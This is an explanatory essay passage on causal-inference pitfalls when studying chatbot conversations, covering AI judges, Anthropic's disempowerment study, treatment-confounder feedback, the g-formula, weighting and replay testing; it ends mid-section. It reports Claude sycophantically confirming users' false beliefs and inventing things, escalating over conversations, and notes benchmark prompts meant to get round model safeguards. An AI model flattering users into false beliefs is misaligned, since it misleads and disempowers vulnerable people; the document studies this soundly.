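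Automated speech research has a similar problem. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) describes software that sorts household recordings by speaker and mistakes some adult speech for a child's. When adults talk more, the software also detects more child speech, so talkative adults can appear to have talkative children. Random labelling errors usually make associations look weaker. But according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), errors related to the variables under study can bias an estimate in any direction and even reverse its sign.

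Human judges have this problem too. A rater's general impression can affect scores that should be separate, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in essay scoring. On one set of essays, the median halo score was 0.19 for the AI judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The researchers consider the comparison unresolved because the results depended heavily on how they calibrated the measure. Still, the findings give little reason to think that replacing an AI judge with one person would solve the problem.

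### The Claude disempowerment study

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) labelled both users and model behaviour in 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. A transcript seldom shows a person's real values, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms.

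The researchers first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as routine coding help. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment potential and four "amplifying factors". If a conversation had moderate or severe potential, the model also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from these ratings and machine-written summaries of groups of conversations.

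Anthropic gives the severe rates as follows:

| Label | What the judge looks for | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms false beliefs or makes things up | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user leaves personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability (factor) | The user is in crisis or badly isolated | 1 in 300 |
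| Attachment (factor) | The user's sense of self depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (factor) | The user can't cope without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection (factor) | The user treats Claude as a master or parent | 1 in 3,900 |

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and occurred in under 1% of those about software development. Reality distortion most often happened through sycophantic validation, in which users sought confirmation, got it and built on it. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion, the problem escalated as the conversation went on.

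To validate the labels, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". In a separate test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the screener wrongly removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential or factors. It removed 78% of that sample, compared with 93% of the main one, so its error rate in the main study may differ.

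In these checks, the judge mostly agreed with a person who had read the same transcript. Their agreement doesn't establish what the user was like before Claude replied. Accuracy was also measured separately for each label, so we can't tell from the figures whether the judge's errors on vulnerability and on distortion tend to occur in the same conversations.

### Where a causal reading would go wrong

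Disempowerment potential generally increased with the severity of each amplifying factor. Vulnerable or attached users may bring out worse behaviour in Claude, but Claude's behaviour could also raise the factor ratings, because Opus 4.5 rated the factors from whole transcripts. For example, a user may tell Claude that it understands her better than anyone because it has spent fifty messages agreeing with her. Anthropic writes that the factors "predicted" disempowerment potential, which is true only in the statistical sense, since both labels come from the same finished conversation.

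Some of the association also comes from the instructions to the judge. A high-stakes topic, such as a mental health crisis, raises the severity rating for reality distortion, and a mental health crisis also makes a user count as "vulnerable". Pushback from the user counts against both reality distortion and authority projection. Sharma and colleagues tried to keep the labels separate. For instance, a user who repeatedly asks Claude what to do does not count as projecting authority unless she explicitly places Claude's judgment above her own. This reduces the overlap, but the labels still share the rules about stakes and pushback.

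A second kind of conditioning affects the rates of actual harm. Sharma and colleagues report that harm was more common when the factors were more severe, but they calculated this only among conversations with at least moderate potential. A conversation can reach that level because Claude endorsed something wildly false or because the user was in crisis, which raised the stakes. Among the flagged conversations, stable users may therefore have received worse replies than users in crisis, which would make vulnerability look less important than it is. A bias in the other direction is also plausible, because an attached user who exchanges 200 messages with Claude has more opportunities to mention that she sent the text it wrote. The overall rates of 0.048% for actual reality distortion and 0.018% for actual action distortion are shares of all conversations, so they avoid the first bias, but Sharma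 and colleagues say they are probably underestimates.

The researchers labelled 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. Approval was higher than this in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion of reality, value judgments or actions. In conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was still above average for reality distortion but well below average for value judgments and actions.

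The reply can affect who rates it. Imagine that 1,000 people get a flattering reply and 1,000 get a candid one, and half of each group are pleased. If 10% of both pleased and displeased users rate the candid reply, it gets 50 positive and 50 negative ratings. If flattery makes pleased users twice as likely to leave a rating, the flattering reply gets 100 positive and 50 negative ratings. Its approval rate is then 67% instead of 50%, even though the same share of people liked each reply.

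The pushback rule may add to this. A user who objects to what Claude told her is probably more likely to click thumbs down, and her objection makes the judge less likely to flag the conversation for reality distortion. Flagged conversations would then have better ratings even if users didn't care about distortion.

Sharma and colleagues are careful about most of this. They describe the factors as correlated with disempowerment, though the name "amplifying factors" suggests causation. They call for randomised trials and note that they have no data on how users would have rated a different reply.

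In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, close to the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. According to the paper, the data don't support attributing the rise to any model version. The rise was gradual, and it also occurred within high-risk topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain it. Users also appeared more vulnerable over time, which could mean that they had worse problems, that they were more willing to disclose them, or that different people were giving feedback. If newer models encouraged disclosure, comparing versions at equal levels of labelled vulnerability would remove part of the models' effect.

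One experiment in the study avoids these problems by comparing replies to identical histories. The researchers took 360 synthetic conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 possible replies to each. They then selected the replies scored highest by a preference model, which is used during training to score replies according to what people are likely to prefer. This selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The result is evidence about what the preference model rewards on difficult prompts, but the AI grader was noisy and the result may not apply to ordinary users' ratings.

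### Labelling users from their opening messages

A researcher can prevent the first reply from affecting a trait label by showing the classifier only what the user wrote before that reply. This can't prime the user, whereas a survey question before the chat could. Blackwell and colleagues weigh that risk of priming against post-treatment bias. But if people have already used the assigned model for months, that experience may have changed how they write their opening messages.

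Opening messages are short, so labels based on them can miss many vulnerable users. In the example of the warm and reserved chatbots, suppose that 30% of vulnerable users and 5% of the others mention distress in their first message. The classifier now labels 100 users in each group as vulnerable. Under either chatbot, 34% of labelled users and 16% of unlabelled users end up with a false belief, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. But the classifier misses 140 of the 200 vulnerable users, and the 18-point gap between labelled and unlabelled users understates the true 40-point gap between vulnerable users and the rest.

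Noise of this kind does little harm when the company assigns chatbots at random, but much more when users choose their own. If 300 of the warm chatbot's 1,000 users are vulnerable and only 100 of the reserved one's are, the raw comparison shows 8 points more false belief with the warm chatbot, even though neither chatbot has any effect. Adjusting for the label from the opening message reduces this difference only to about 7 points. An analyst would have to report that most of the confounding could remain.

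Some traits may not appear in an opening message. Dependence on Claude often becomes clear only when someone describes how she uses it. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest labelling the user's state at each turn from the conversation so far. Such a label works for studying the effect of the next reply because it comes before that reply. But a label based on the first four exchanges is still post-treatment if the question is which model the user should have had from the start.

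### Hiding text from the judge

A label based only on the user's messages can still be post-treatment, because the model's replies affect what the user writes next. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of how people seek health information from chatbots, used a classifier instructed to ignore the assistant's messages and to select a conversation if more than half of the user's messages fitted its health categories. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions about symptoms will get more health messages from the same person, so it can change the label.

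Hiding the treatment from the judge is more useful when the judge is rating an outcome, because the aim is to keep the judge from expecting a particular result while leaving the effect in the text. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings about risky chatbot replies by hiding them in the first week and showing them in the second. A judge classified what each person wrote after a flagged reply without being told which week it came from.

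In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried to hide the treatment from the AI judges that scored their transcripts. They ran nine simulated users through three versions of a chatbot, producing 27 conversations of 12 turns each. One version got periodic reminders to stay grounded, one got a safety-minded persona at the start, and one got neither. Before scoring, they removed the system messages, the intervention prompts and the model's reasoning. The judges then rated how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

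Periodic reminders lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73), and their effect did not differ detectably from the persona's. But a simple classifier could still identify the version from the masked replies in 15 of the 27 conversations (55.6%, compared with 33.3% by chance), so Liu and colleagues call the test prompt-masked and not fully blinded. Some of this leakage is unavoidable, because an intervention that changes how a chatbot behaves will usually change its wording too.

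For a trait label, the analyst needs to remove the treatment's influence altogether. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, show what can happen otherwise. They define treatment leakage as text that still depends on the treatment after accounting for the confounder the text is meant to measure. They used a language model to write documents in which some paragraphs reflected the confounder and others the treatment, and set the true effect at 5:

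| What the analysis adjusted for | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The confounder itself | 5.5 |
| No text | −2.3 |
| The full text | −7.0 |
| The text without the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 |
| The text with confounder paragraphs removed too | −2.9 |

Adjusting for the full text was worse than ignoring the text. Removing exactly the right paragraphs fixed most of the error, but removing too much brought the error back. In this simulation, the researchers knew which paragraphs to remove. Daoud and colleagues point out that this separation may be impossible if the treatment affects the tone of a whole document. Opening messages are easy to separate by position, but a later message can reflect both the user's disposition and the chatbot's influence in the same sentence.

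Richer summaries of the text can make this worse. Many analysts turn a document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and adjust for that. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proves that if R is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing the treatment from the embedding, then at most R/α of documents have a probability of treatment between α and 1 − α. For example, if the best classifier can guess the chatbot version from an embedding of the whole transcript with 1% error, at most 10% of conversations have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the rest have hardly any comparable conversations with the other version.

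Neubrander and colleagues recommend masking the words that define the treatment before training the embedding. This works best when those words are known, such as "loved" and "hated" in a study of positive reviews. The pattern of masks can still reveal the treatment, and removing everything that predicts the treatment would also remove the confounders. No fixed list of words captures a chatbot's influence on how a user writes, so the method is harder to apply to later user turns.

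### Using separate judges

Researchers often ask a judge for one rating at a time to reduce halo effects, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main tests. But two separate requests to the same model can still produce related errors. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) says the assumption of independent errors is easier to defend when the measurements come from different models.

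Using different models to judge the user's traits and the replies takes more work, because each judge needs its own validation, and the models may still react alike to dramatic writing. If the trait judge reads later user turns, its label can also still reflect the model's influence on the user. It is better to have one model rate the user from the opening message alone and another rate the replies from the conversation. The second judge still has to read the user's claims to decide whether agreeing with them was sycophantic, so the wording that led the first judge to call the user vulnerable can also sway the second.

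## When a user turn is both a result of one reply and a cause of the next

An analyst who wants the effect of a chatbot's first reply can ignore what the user writes afterwards. This doesn't work when the question is about several replies, such as how much more likely a user is to blame the phone mast if the chatbot agrees with her every time instead of never. Her second message may have led the chatbot to agree again, and it may also reflect how convinced she already was. In that case it confounds the effect of the second reply, and the analyst has to account for it. But the message is also partly a result of the first reply, so controlling for it in the usual way introduces collider bias.

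Epidemiologists call this treatment-confounder feedback. Hernán and Robins (2024) illustrate it with HIV care in their textbook *Causal Inference*. Doctors use a patient's CD4 immune cell count to decide whether to treat, and treatment then raises the count. Other names for the problem include "intermediate", "post-treatment" and "treatment-induced" confounding (Evidence for Action, *Methods Notes*, 2021).

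### An example with two replies

Suppose 2,000 users tell a chatbot that they suspect the mast. The first reply agrees with a random half of them (A_1 = 1). Half the users in each group are strongly convinced from the start (U = 1), but nobody records which. A user's chance of doubling down in her next message (M = 1) is 0.1 + 0.4A_1 + 0.4U. The second reply agrees (A_2 = 1) with 80% of the users who double down and 20% of the others. A user's chance of ending up with the false belief is 0.1 + 0.5U + 0.1A_1 + 0.1A_2.

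Each agreement adds 10 points to that chance, so always agreeing instead of never agreeing has a true effect of 20 points. The analyst sees only these counts:

| First reply | User's next message | Second reply | Users with the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't agree | Doesn't double down | Doesn't agree | 156 of 560 (27.9%) |
| Doesn't agree | Doesn't double down | Agrees | 53 of 140 (37.9%) |
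| Doesn't agree | Doubles down | Doesn't agree | 31 of 60 (51.7%) |
| Doesn't agree | Doubles down | Agrees | 148 of 240 (61.7%) |
| Agrees | Doesn't double down | Doesn't agree | 68 of 240 (28.3%) |
| Agrees | Doesn't double down | Agrees | 23 of 60 (38.3%) |
| Agrees | Doubles down | Doesn't agree | 73 of 140 (52.1%) |
| Agrees | Doubles down | Agrees | 348 of 560 (62.1%) |

Comparing everyone who got two agreements with everyone who got none gives

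(23 + 348)/620 − (156 + 31)/620 = 184/620 = 29.7 points

This is too high because convinced users double down more often, and doubling down usually gets them a second agreement. Of the 620 users who got two agreements, 370 were strongly convinced at the start, compared with 250 of the 620 who got none.

Comparing only users who sent the same kind of message gives

Doubled down: 348/560 − 31/60 = 10.5 points

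Did not: 23/60 − 156/560 = 10.5 points

This estimate is too low because of collider bias. Among users who doubled down, 64% of those with two agreements were convinced from the start, compared with 83% of those with none. Adjusting for the message changes the error from +9.7 points to −9.5.

Hernán and Robins give a similar example, an imaginary trial of 32,000 people with HIV in which treatment has no effect at either of two times. Comparing people treated both times with people never treated gives a difference of −13.3 on a health score. Comparing only people with the same CD4 level gives −8 at both levels, so no weighted average could give the correct answer of zero. Hernán and Robins add that regression and matching cannot solve the problem, because they also compare people with the same value of the confounder. In the chatbot example, a regression on the number of agreeing replies,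 controlling for doubling down, would put the effect of two agreements at 9.2 points.

These problems don't arise if the question is only about the first reply. Of the 1,000 users whose first reply agreed, 512 end up with the false belief, compared with 388 of the other 1,000. The difference of 12.4 points is the correct total effect of the first reply, including the effect of the extra second agreements it leads to.

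### The g-formula

James Robins published a solution in 1986, in a paper about workers exposed to a hazard for years. Workers who fall ill tend to leave the job, so the people with the longest exposure can look healthier than the rest. His g-formula, applied to the two replies, is

E[Y(a_1, a_2)] = Σ_m E[Y | A_1 = a_1, M = m, A_2 = a_2] × P(M = m | A_1 = a_1)

The left side is the average outcome if every user got replies a_1 and a_2. The right side takes the share of believers among users who got those replies, separately for each kind of message, and averages these shares according to how common each kind of message is after first reply a_1. In the example, 70% of users double down after an agreeing first reply and 30% do so otherwise:

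Always agree: 0.7 × 348/560 + 0.3 × 23/60 = 0.435 + 0.115 = 55%

Never agree: 0.3 × 31/60 + 0.7 × 156/560 = 0.155 + 0.195 = 35%

The difference is 20 points, which is correct. The formula compares users who sent the same message to estimate the effect of the second reply, but still allows the mix of messages to change in response to the first.

Hernán and Robins list three conditions for the g-formula, which also apply to the two methods below. Sequential exchangeability requires that, among users with the same recorded past, the reply a user gets be unrelated to the outcomes she would have under each possible reply. The example meets this condition even though U is unrecorded, because U affects the second reply only through M. Positivity requires that each reply under study sometimes occur after every relevant kind of message. If the chatbot agreed with everyone who doubled down, we could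 not learn from the data what happens to such users when it does not agree. Consistency requires that "agreeing" be defined precisely enough that a user's observed outcome is the one she would have had if someone had assigned her that reply.

The recorded past has to include the model's earlier replies as well as the user's turns, because the model takes those replies as input and may produce later ones that are consistent with them. This makes labelling errors more serious. If an AI judge mislabels some first replies at random, the second reply can appear to have an effect when it has none.

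The same framework includes a simple test, called the g-null test, of whether the replies affect the outcome at all. The analyst compares outcomes by first reply, and then by second reply among users with the same first reply and the same kind of message. If the three conditions hold and neither comparison shows a difference, no sequence of replies would change the outcome. In the HIV example, both differences are zero, although the standard analyses gave −13.3 and −8. In the chatbot example, the differences are 12.4 and 10 points.

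### Weighting by how likely each reply was

Another solution is inverse-probability weighting, which Robins, Hernán and Brumback (2000) developed for treatments that vary over time. It counts each user in inverse proportion to the chance of the reply she got. A user who doubled down had an 80% chance of a second agreement, so if she got one she counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 users. A user who didn't double down had only a 20% chance, so if the chatbot agreed with her anyway she counts as five. Everyone had a 50% chance of either first reply, so weighting for that reply changes nothing here. The weighted shares of believers are

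Always agree: (348 × 1.25 + 23 × 5)/(560 × 1.25 + 60 × 5) = 550/1,000 = 55%

Never agree: (156 × 1.25 + 31 × 5)/(560 × 1.25 + 60 × 5) = 350/1,000 = 35%

In the weighted data, the second reply no longer depends on the user's message, so the message is no longer a confounder and the analyst doesn't need to hold it fixed. With more than two replies, the analyst can use the weighted data to fit a marginal structural model, which relates the outcome to, say, the number of agreements.

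Weighting and the g-formula need the same three conditions but require the analyst to model different things. The g-formula needs a model of the outcome and of what users write after each reply, while weighting needs the probability of each reply. In medicine, researchers have to estimate how likely a doctor was to prescribe a drug. A company that still has the original model and its full input can get a better estimate by running the model on the same history many times and counting how often it agrees.

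### Sequential g-estimation

In *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) discuss the practice of controlling for a variable on the causal path to see whether the treatment effect disappears. They recommend instead estimating a controlled direct effect with sequential g-estimation, a method from biostatistics. In the chatbot example, the controlled direct effect is the effect the first reply would have if the second reply were the same for everyone.

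The method has two steps. The software guide *Sequential g-estimation* describes the first as regressing the outcome on the later variable, the treatment, the intermediate confounders and any baseline confounders. Here that means regressing belief on the second reply, the first reply and the user's message. The regression correctly estimates that a second agreement adds 10 points. Its coefficient for the first reply, 0.5 points, is biased because the regression holds the message fixed, so the analyst should ignore it.

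The second step is to subtract the second reply's effect from each user's outcome and compare the two first-reply groups without controlling for the message. Of the 1,000 users whose first reply agreed, 620 also got a second reply that agreed, so the number of believers falls from 512 to 512 − 62 = 450. In the other group, 380 got a second reply that agreed, so the number falls from 388 to 388 − 38 = 350. The 10-point difference is the direct effect of the first reply. Adding the 10 points for the second reply gives 20 again.

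Sequential g-estimation requires that, given what came before each reply, no unrecorded factor affects both that reply and the outcome. It also requires that the regressions have the right form. Zhou and Wodtke (2018) point out that applications usually assume the later variable has the same effect at every value of the intermediate confounder. Suppose instead that a second agreement adds 20 points for users who doubled down and nothing for the others. The standard version would estimate the first reply's direct effect at 14 points, but the true effect is 10 if the second reply never agrees and 18 if it always does.

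Zhou and Wodtke's alternative, regression-with-residuals, can allow for such differences. It takes the code for each user's message, subtracts the average code for messages that followed the same first reply, and uses the result in the regression. In the original example, the coefficient on the first reply is then 10 points, the correct value.

### Do a user's traits affect the reply if the history is the same?

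All three methods depend on the recorded past containing everything that affects both the next reply and the outcome. Fresh and Shin state this for conversations as sequential history ignorability:

A_t ⊥ Y(H_t, a_t) | H_t

The symbol ⊥ means "is unrelated to", so this condition is sequential exchangeability, where the recorded past is the full history. They add versions of consistency and positivity for messages, and argue that all three assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

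Their first proposition is that a comparison of users who got different messages mixes the effect of the message with differences in the histories that led to it. This is true, and the 29.7-point estimate is an example. But Fresh and Shin also argue that bias remains among users with identical histories. In their appendix, the bias from comparing replies a and a′ after history h is

(E[Y(h, a) | A = a, H = h] − E[Y(h, a) | H = h]) − (E[Y(h, a′) | A = a′, H = h] − E[Y(h, a′) | H = h])

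Each bracket is the difference, in expected outcome under one reply, between the users who got that reply and all users with that history. Fresh and Shin reason that the brackets need not be zero, because a user's traits may affect which reply she gets even when the history is the same:

P(A = a | H = h, U = u) ≠ P(A = a | H = h)

This conflicts with their own definition of a policy, in which the history alone determines the distribution of replies. Under that definition, the two probabilities are equal. If an anxious user and a calm one have identical histories, only randomness in text generation determines which reply each gets, and both brackets are zero.

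The claim is more convincing for human conversation partners, who may hear hesitation in a voice or already know the person. Fresh and Shin accept that the assumption could hold in principle if the observed history were a sufficient summary of the conversation. With an AI model, that depends on whether the log contains the model's complete input, not on whether it captures everything about the user.

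Many logs don't record everything that affects both the model's reply and the user's next turn. Suppose 1,000 users have identical logged histories, but the model also has a saved memory, missing from the log, that 500 of them have worried about their health before. It agrees with 80% of those 500 and 40% of the others. Whatever the reply, 70% of the worriers and 30% of the others later blame a phone mast for their symptoms. Then 340 of the 600 users who got agreement blame the mast (56.7%), compared with 160 of the other 400 (40%). Comparing these groups would suggest that agreement raises the share who blame the mast by 16.7 percentage points, when it has no effect.

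Unlogged system prompts can cause the same error. A health app and a general assistant may use the same model with different instructions, and worried people may be more common on the health app. A router causes it too if it chooses a model partly from a user's account settings and the log doesn't record which model answered. Model updates can also cause it, because the same words may have gone to one version in March and another in June, when different people were using the product. Recording the full input and exact model version for every reply would prevent all these errors.

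The problem returns when an analyst reduces the history to a few codes, for example by coding both calm and frantic messages as "firm". Fresh and Shin show in a second appendix that replacing the history with a summary is safe only if the summary captures everything that affects both the reply and the outcome. The doubling-down example meets this condition by assumption, because whether the user doubled down is the only feature of the message that affects the chatbot's reply.

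Coding replies also makes the consistency assumption harder to defend. In an example from Fresh and Shin, a chatbot writes "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" to two people. The sentence seems sincere after a long, respectful exchange but patronising after a series of dismissive replies. This difference in meaning causes no problem if the analyst compares replies after the same full history, but if the analyst codes both replies as "validating" and pools them, the estimate averages two different treatments.

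### Why complete histories are hard to use

Adjusting for the complete history solves the confounding problem but leaves almost no comparable conversations. Many people may open with the same short question, but by the third message hardly any two conversations are identical. Fresh and Shin say that each history may be effectively unique. Even rough coding doesn't help much, because with ten yes-or-no codes for each exchange, a conversation of five exchanges has 2^50 possible histories, more than a quadrillion.

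Positivity can fail even if many histories are similar. Fresh and Shin imagine a user who repeatedly expresses distrust of elections to a chatbot that always responds civilly. If the chatbot is never rude after such a history, the log contains no evidence of what effect rudeness would have had.

Weighting avoids the need to match histories, but the weights multiply from turn to turn. Suppose a model has a two-thirds chance of agreeing with its user at each turn, independently of what came before. A researcher has 10,000 conversations and wants to know the effect of ten agreements in a row. Each agreement multiplies a conversation's weight by 1/(2/3) = 1.5, and a single disagreement reduces it to zero.

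A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each conversation. When the weights average 1, this equals the number of conversations divided by the average squared weight, which is also called the second moment. For one turn, the second moment is 2/3 × 1.5² = 1.5. Over ten independent turns it is 1.5^10, or about 57.7, and

10,000/57.7 ≈ 173

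The 10,000 conversations therefore give an effective sample size of about 173. In this example, 173 is also the expected number of conversations in which the model agreed all ten times, and the others contribute nothing to the estimate. The expected number is 3 for twenty agreements in a row and 0.17 for ten disagreements in a row. The log therefore probably contains no conversation with ten disagreements, in which case the researcher cannot compare always agreeing with never agreeing.

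Analysts often cap the largest weights, which makes estimates more stable but brings back some of the confounding. They can also study a smaller change. If the model agreed 60% of the time instead of 67%, the second moment of the weights would be only 1.02 per turn and about 1.22 over ten turns, so the 10,000 conversations would give about as much information as 8,200 unweighted ones. A company considering a slightly less agreeable model could learn much more from its logs than a researcher interested in constant agreement, provided the change affects only how often the model agrees.

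The g-formula doesn't use these weights, but it needs a model of what users would write after replies they never received. That model can be a simple regression if user turns are reduced to a few codes, but using the full text means simulating the users.

### Two studies of people talking to people

Zhang and colleagues estimated what would happen if the crisis line they studied gave a conversation to a counsellor with different habits, which they call the allocation effect. Estimating this instead of the effect of a particular message meant they did not need to hold histories fixed.

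A counsellor's habits are visible only in conversations, where clients influence them, so a counsellor who happened to get many grateful clients would seem both cheerful and effective. Zhang and colleagues measured each counsellor's habits in even-numbered conversations and outcomes in odd-numbered ones. The two sets involve different clients, so luck in one doesn't carry over to the other. They also compared outcomes only within shifts, as described earlier.

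The study used the first 80 conversations from each of 4,861 counsellors who had taken at least 80. One outcome was the client's rating of whether the conversation was helpful, which was available for 29% of conversations. The other was whether the conversation reached a proper close or the client stopped responding.

Several apparent effects shrank or vanished. Conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages and the rest averaged 20.0, but this is partly because a client who leaves cuts the conversation short. The link between a counsellor's typical conversation length and closure became much weaker after the split, and was not significant once the comparison was also made within shifts. Positive language also reflected mainly the circumstances of the conversation. Counsellors who wrote longer messages, or whose wording was closer to the client's, still looked more likely to get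 good ratings.

Zhang and colleagues then used habits from each counsellor's first 40 conversations to predict which of two counsellors on a shift would do better in the next 40. The predictions were right 56.6% of the time for ratings, compared with 53.1% for predictions based on past ratings. For closure they were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. In a simulation that gave each shift's conversations to the top quarter of counsellors by predicted rating, ratings improved in 74% of shifts.

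These results can guide the choice of counsellors, but telling counsellors to write more might not help, because those who write long messages may also be more patient. A company could use the same approach for chatbots by randomly assigning users to different versions, then measuring how often each version agrees in one half of the conversations and what users believe in the other half. But a company testing five versions has only five cases to compare, instead of 4,861 counsellors, and the versions probably differ in much more than how often they agree.

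In *Estimating Causal Effects of Tone in Online Debates*, Sridhar and Getoor (2019) tried to estimate the effect of individual replies. They took sequences of three posts from 4forums.com, in which one user writes, another replies and the first user writes again. The treatment was the tone of the reply, which human annotators had rated on scales such as nasty to nice and emotional to factual. The outcome was how much the first user's choice of words changed between the two posts. Each sequence contains only one treatment, so there is no feedback within it, although the three posts may come from the middle of a longer argument.

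They adjusted for the debate topic, the emotional words in the first post and the two users' ideologies. To measure ideology, they used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each post as a mixture of those groups. Each analysis used about 1,500 sequences. For the effect of a factual reply, compared with an emotional one, on how much the first user's linguistic style changed, they found:

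| Method | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −2.3 | Not given |
| Regression | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| Both combined | −1.2 | 0.3 |

The combined method gives the right answer in large samples if either the regression or the model of reply probabilities is correct. Its estimate suggests that people stay closer to their original style after a factual reply. With weighting alone, the researchers would have reported no significant effect, even though there was only one reply to weight.

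A larger gap between adjusted and unadjusted estimates isn't a reliable sign of reduced bias. Sridhar and Getoor treat it as one when adding ideology and sentiment moves their estimates further from the unadjusted ones. For example, their estimated effect of nice compared with nasty replies on changes in negative emotion went from −0.8 to about −0.3. But in the phone mast example, controlling for the user's message moved the estimate from 29.7 to 10.5 points and left it almost as far from the true 20.

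They also adjusted for the reply's topic mixture to capture the second user's ideology. But the reply is the treatment, and a factual reply probably uses different words from an emotional one, so this adjustment may have removed part of the effect. This is a form of the treatment leakage that Daoud and colleagues describe. The second user's earlier posts would have been a safer measure. Even then, the two users may have known each other from previous debates, and that history could affect both the tone of the reply and the reaction to it.

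## Replayed user turns and simulated users

Before releasing a new chatbot model, a company can test it on messages that users wrote to the old one. This is cheap, and no user has to read a bad reply. It also avoids collider bias, because both models answer the same messages from the same people. But after their first message, those people were responding to the old model's replies, not the new model's.

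Let M(old) be the later messages a user would write to the old model, and M(new) the ones she would write to the new model. Y(new, M(old)) is the outcome when the new model answers messages meant for the old one. The effect of switching models then has two parts:

Y(new, M(new)) − Y(old, M(old)) = [Y(new, M(old)) − Y(old, M(old))] + [Y(new, M(new)) − Y(new, M(old))]

A replay estimates the first bracket, which is a natural direct effect. It leaves out the second bracket, which is the effect the new model has by changing what users write.

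Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot that they suspect the phone mast. After a tentative second message, the old model endorses the claim 10% of the time and the new one 5%. After a firm second message, the old model endorses it 40% of the time and the new one 30%. But the new model's first replies are warmer, so 700 users send it a firm second message, compared with 300 for the old model.

| | Endorsements after a tentative message | Endorsements after a firm message | All endorsements |
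|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with its own users | 70 of 700 | 120 of 300 | 190 of 1,000 |
| New model with replayed messages | 35 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 125 of 1,000 |
| New model with its own users | 15 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 225 of 1,000 |

Based on the replay, endorsements should fall from 19% to 12.5%, but after release they rise to 22.5%. The replay correctly shows that the new model gives in less often to the same message, but it can't show that more users will send firm messages. The error can also make a better model look worse than it is. If a new model's first reply settled people's worries, it would get fewer firm messages in real use, but a replay would still include all the firm messages sent to the old model.

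A replay estimates the direct effect on the model's behavior better than a regression does, because it doesn't require data on the common causes of the user's message and the outcome. It can't measure effects on the user, such as a change in beliefs, because no user reads the new replies.

Researchers test new models in three main ways, which answer different questions:

| Practice | What comes from the old conversation | Question it answers |
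|---|---|---|
| Replaying every user turn | All the user's messages | How would the new model behave if users wrote the same things whatever it replied? |
| Regenerating the last reply | The whole history, including the old model's replies | What would the new model write next in a conversation that the old model had shaped? |
| Simulating the user | At most the opening message | How would the new model behave with this particular simulator? |

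### When the next message no longer fits

If researchers replay every user turn and let the new model see its own earlier replies, the conversation can stop making sense. A blog post, *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, describes a new model that asks a clarifying question where the old one offered options, but the logged user's next message is still "yes, do option B". An AI judge may then mark the new model down for confusion that its better first reply would have prevented in a real conversation.

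User turns that can be answered without reading what came before are easier to replay, because they won't clash with a different earlier reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* estimates that 36.4% of user turns in multi-turn conversations fit this description. The old model's replies may still have prompted these turns, though. For example, a user may move on to a new question after a full answer but repeat the old one after a poor answer.

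The same study shows that the effect of hiding a chatbot's earlier replies depends on which model wrote them. In its main experiment, four models answered logged user messages with the original chatbot's replies in the history, and hiding those replies modestly lowered answer quality. When the researchers filled the history with each model's own replies instead, hiding them often made little difference.

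Tests with user turns written in advance have the same mismatch. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) compares FairMT-Bench, a social bias test with prewritten user messages, with its own test, in which GPT-4o-mini writes each message after reading the model's last reply. On a five-point scale, the six models' average coherence scores ranged from 3.03 to 3.50 with the prewritten messages and from 4.59 to 4.97 with the responsive ones. How the models compared on bias also differed between the tests. Olmo3-7B looked relatively biased with the prewritten messages but less so with the responsive ones, while Gemma3-12B looked comparatively worse with the responsive ones.

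Hida and colleagues caution that this isn't a controlled comparison. Some of the prewritten conversations use misinformation or try to get around a model's safeguards, which alone could change the ranking. GPT-4o-mini also judged the coherence of conversations it had helped to write. Three of the researchers checked 125 sampled turns from the responsive test and found 99% of the user messages coherent, so bias towards its own writing probably doesn't fully explain the judge's high scores.

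### Regenerating only the last reply

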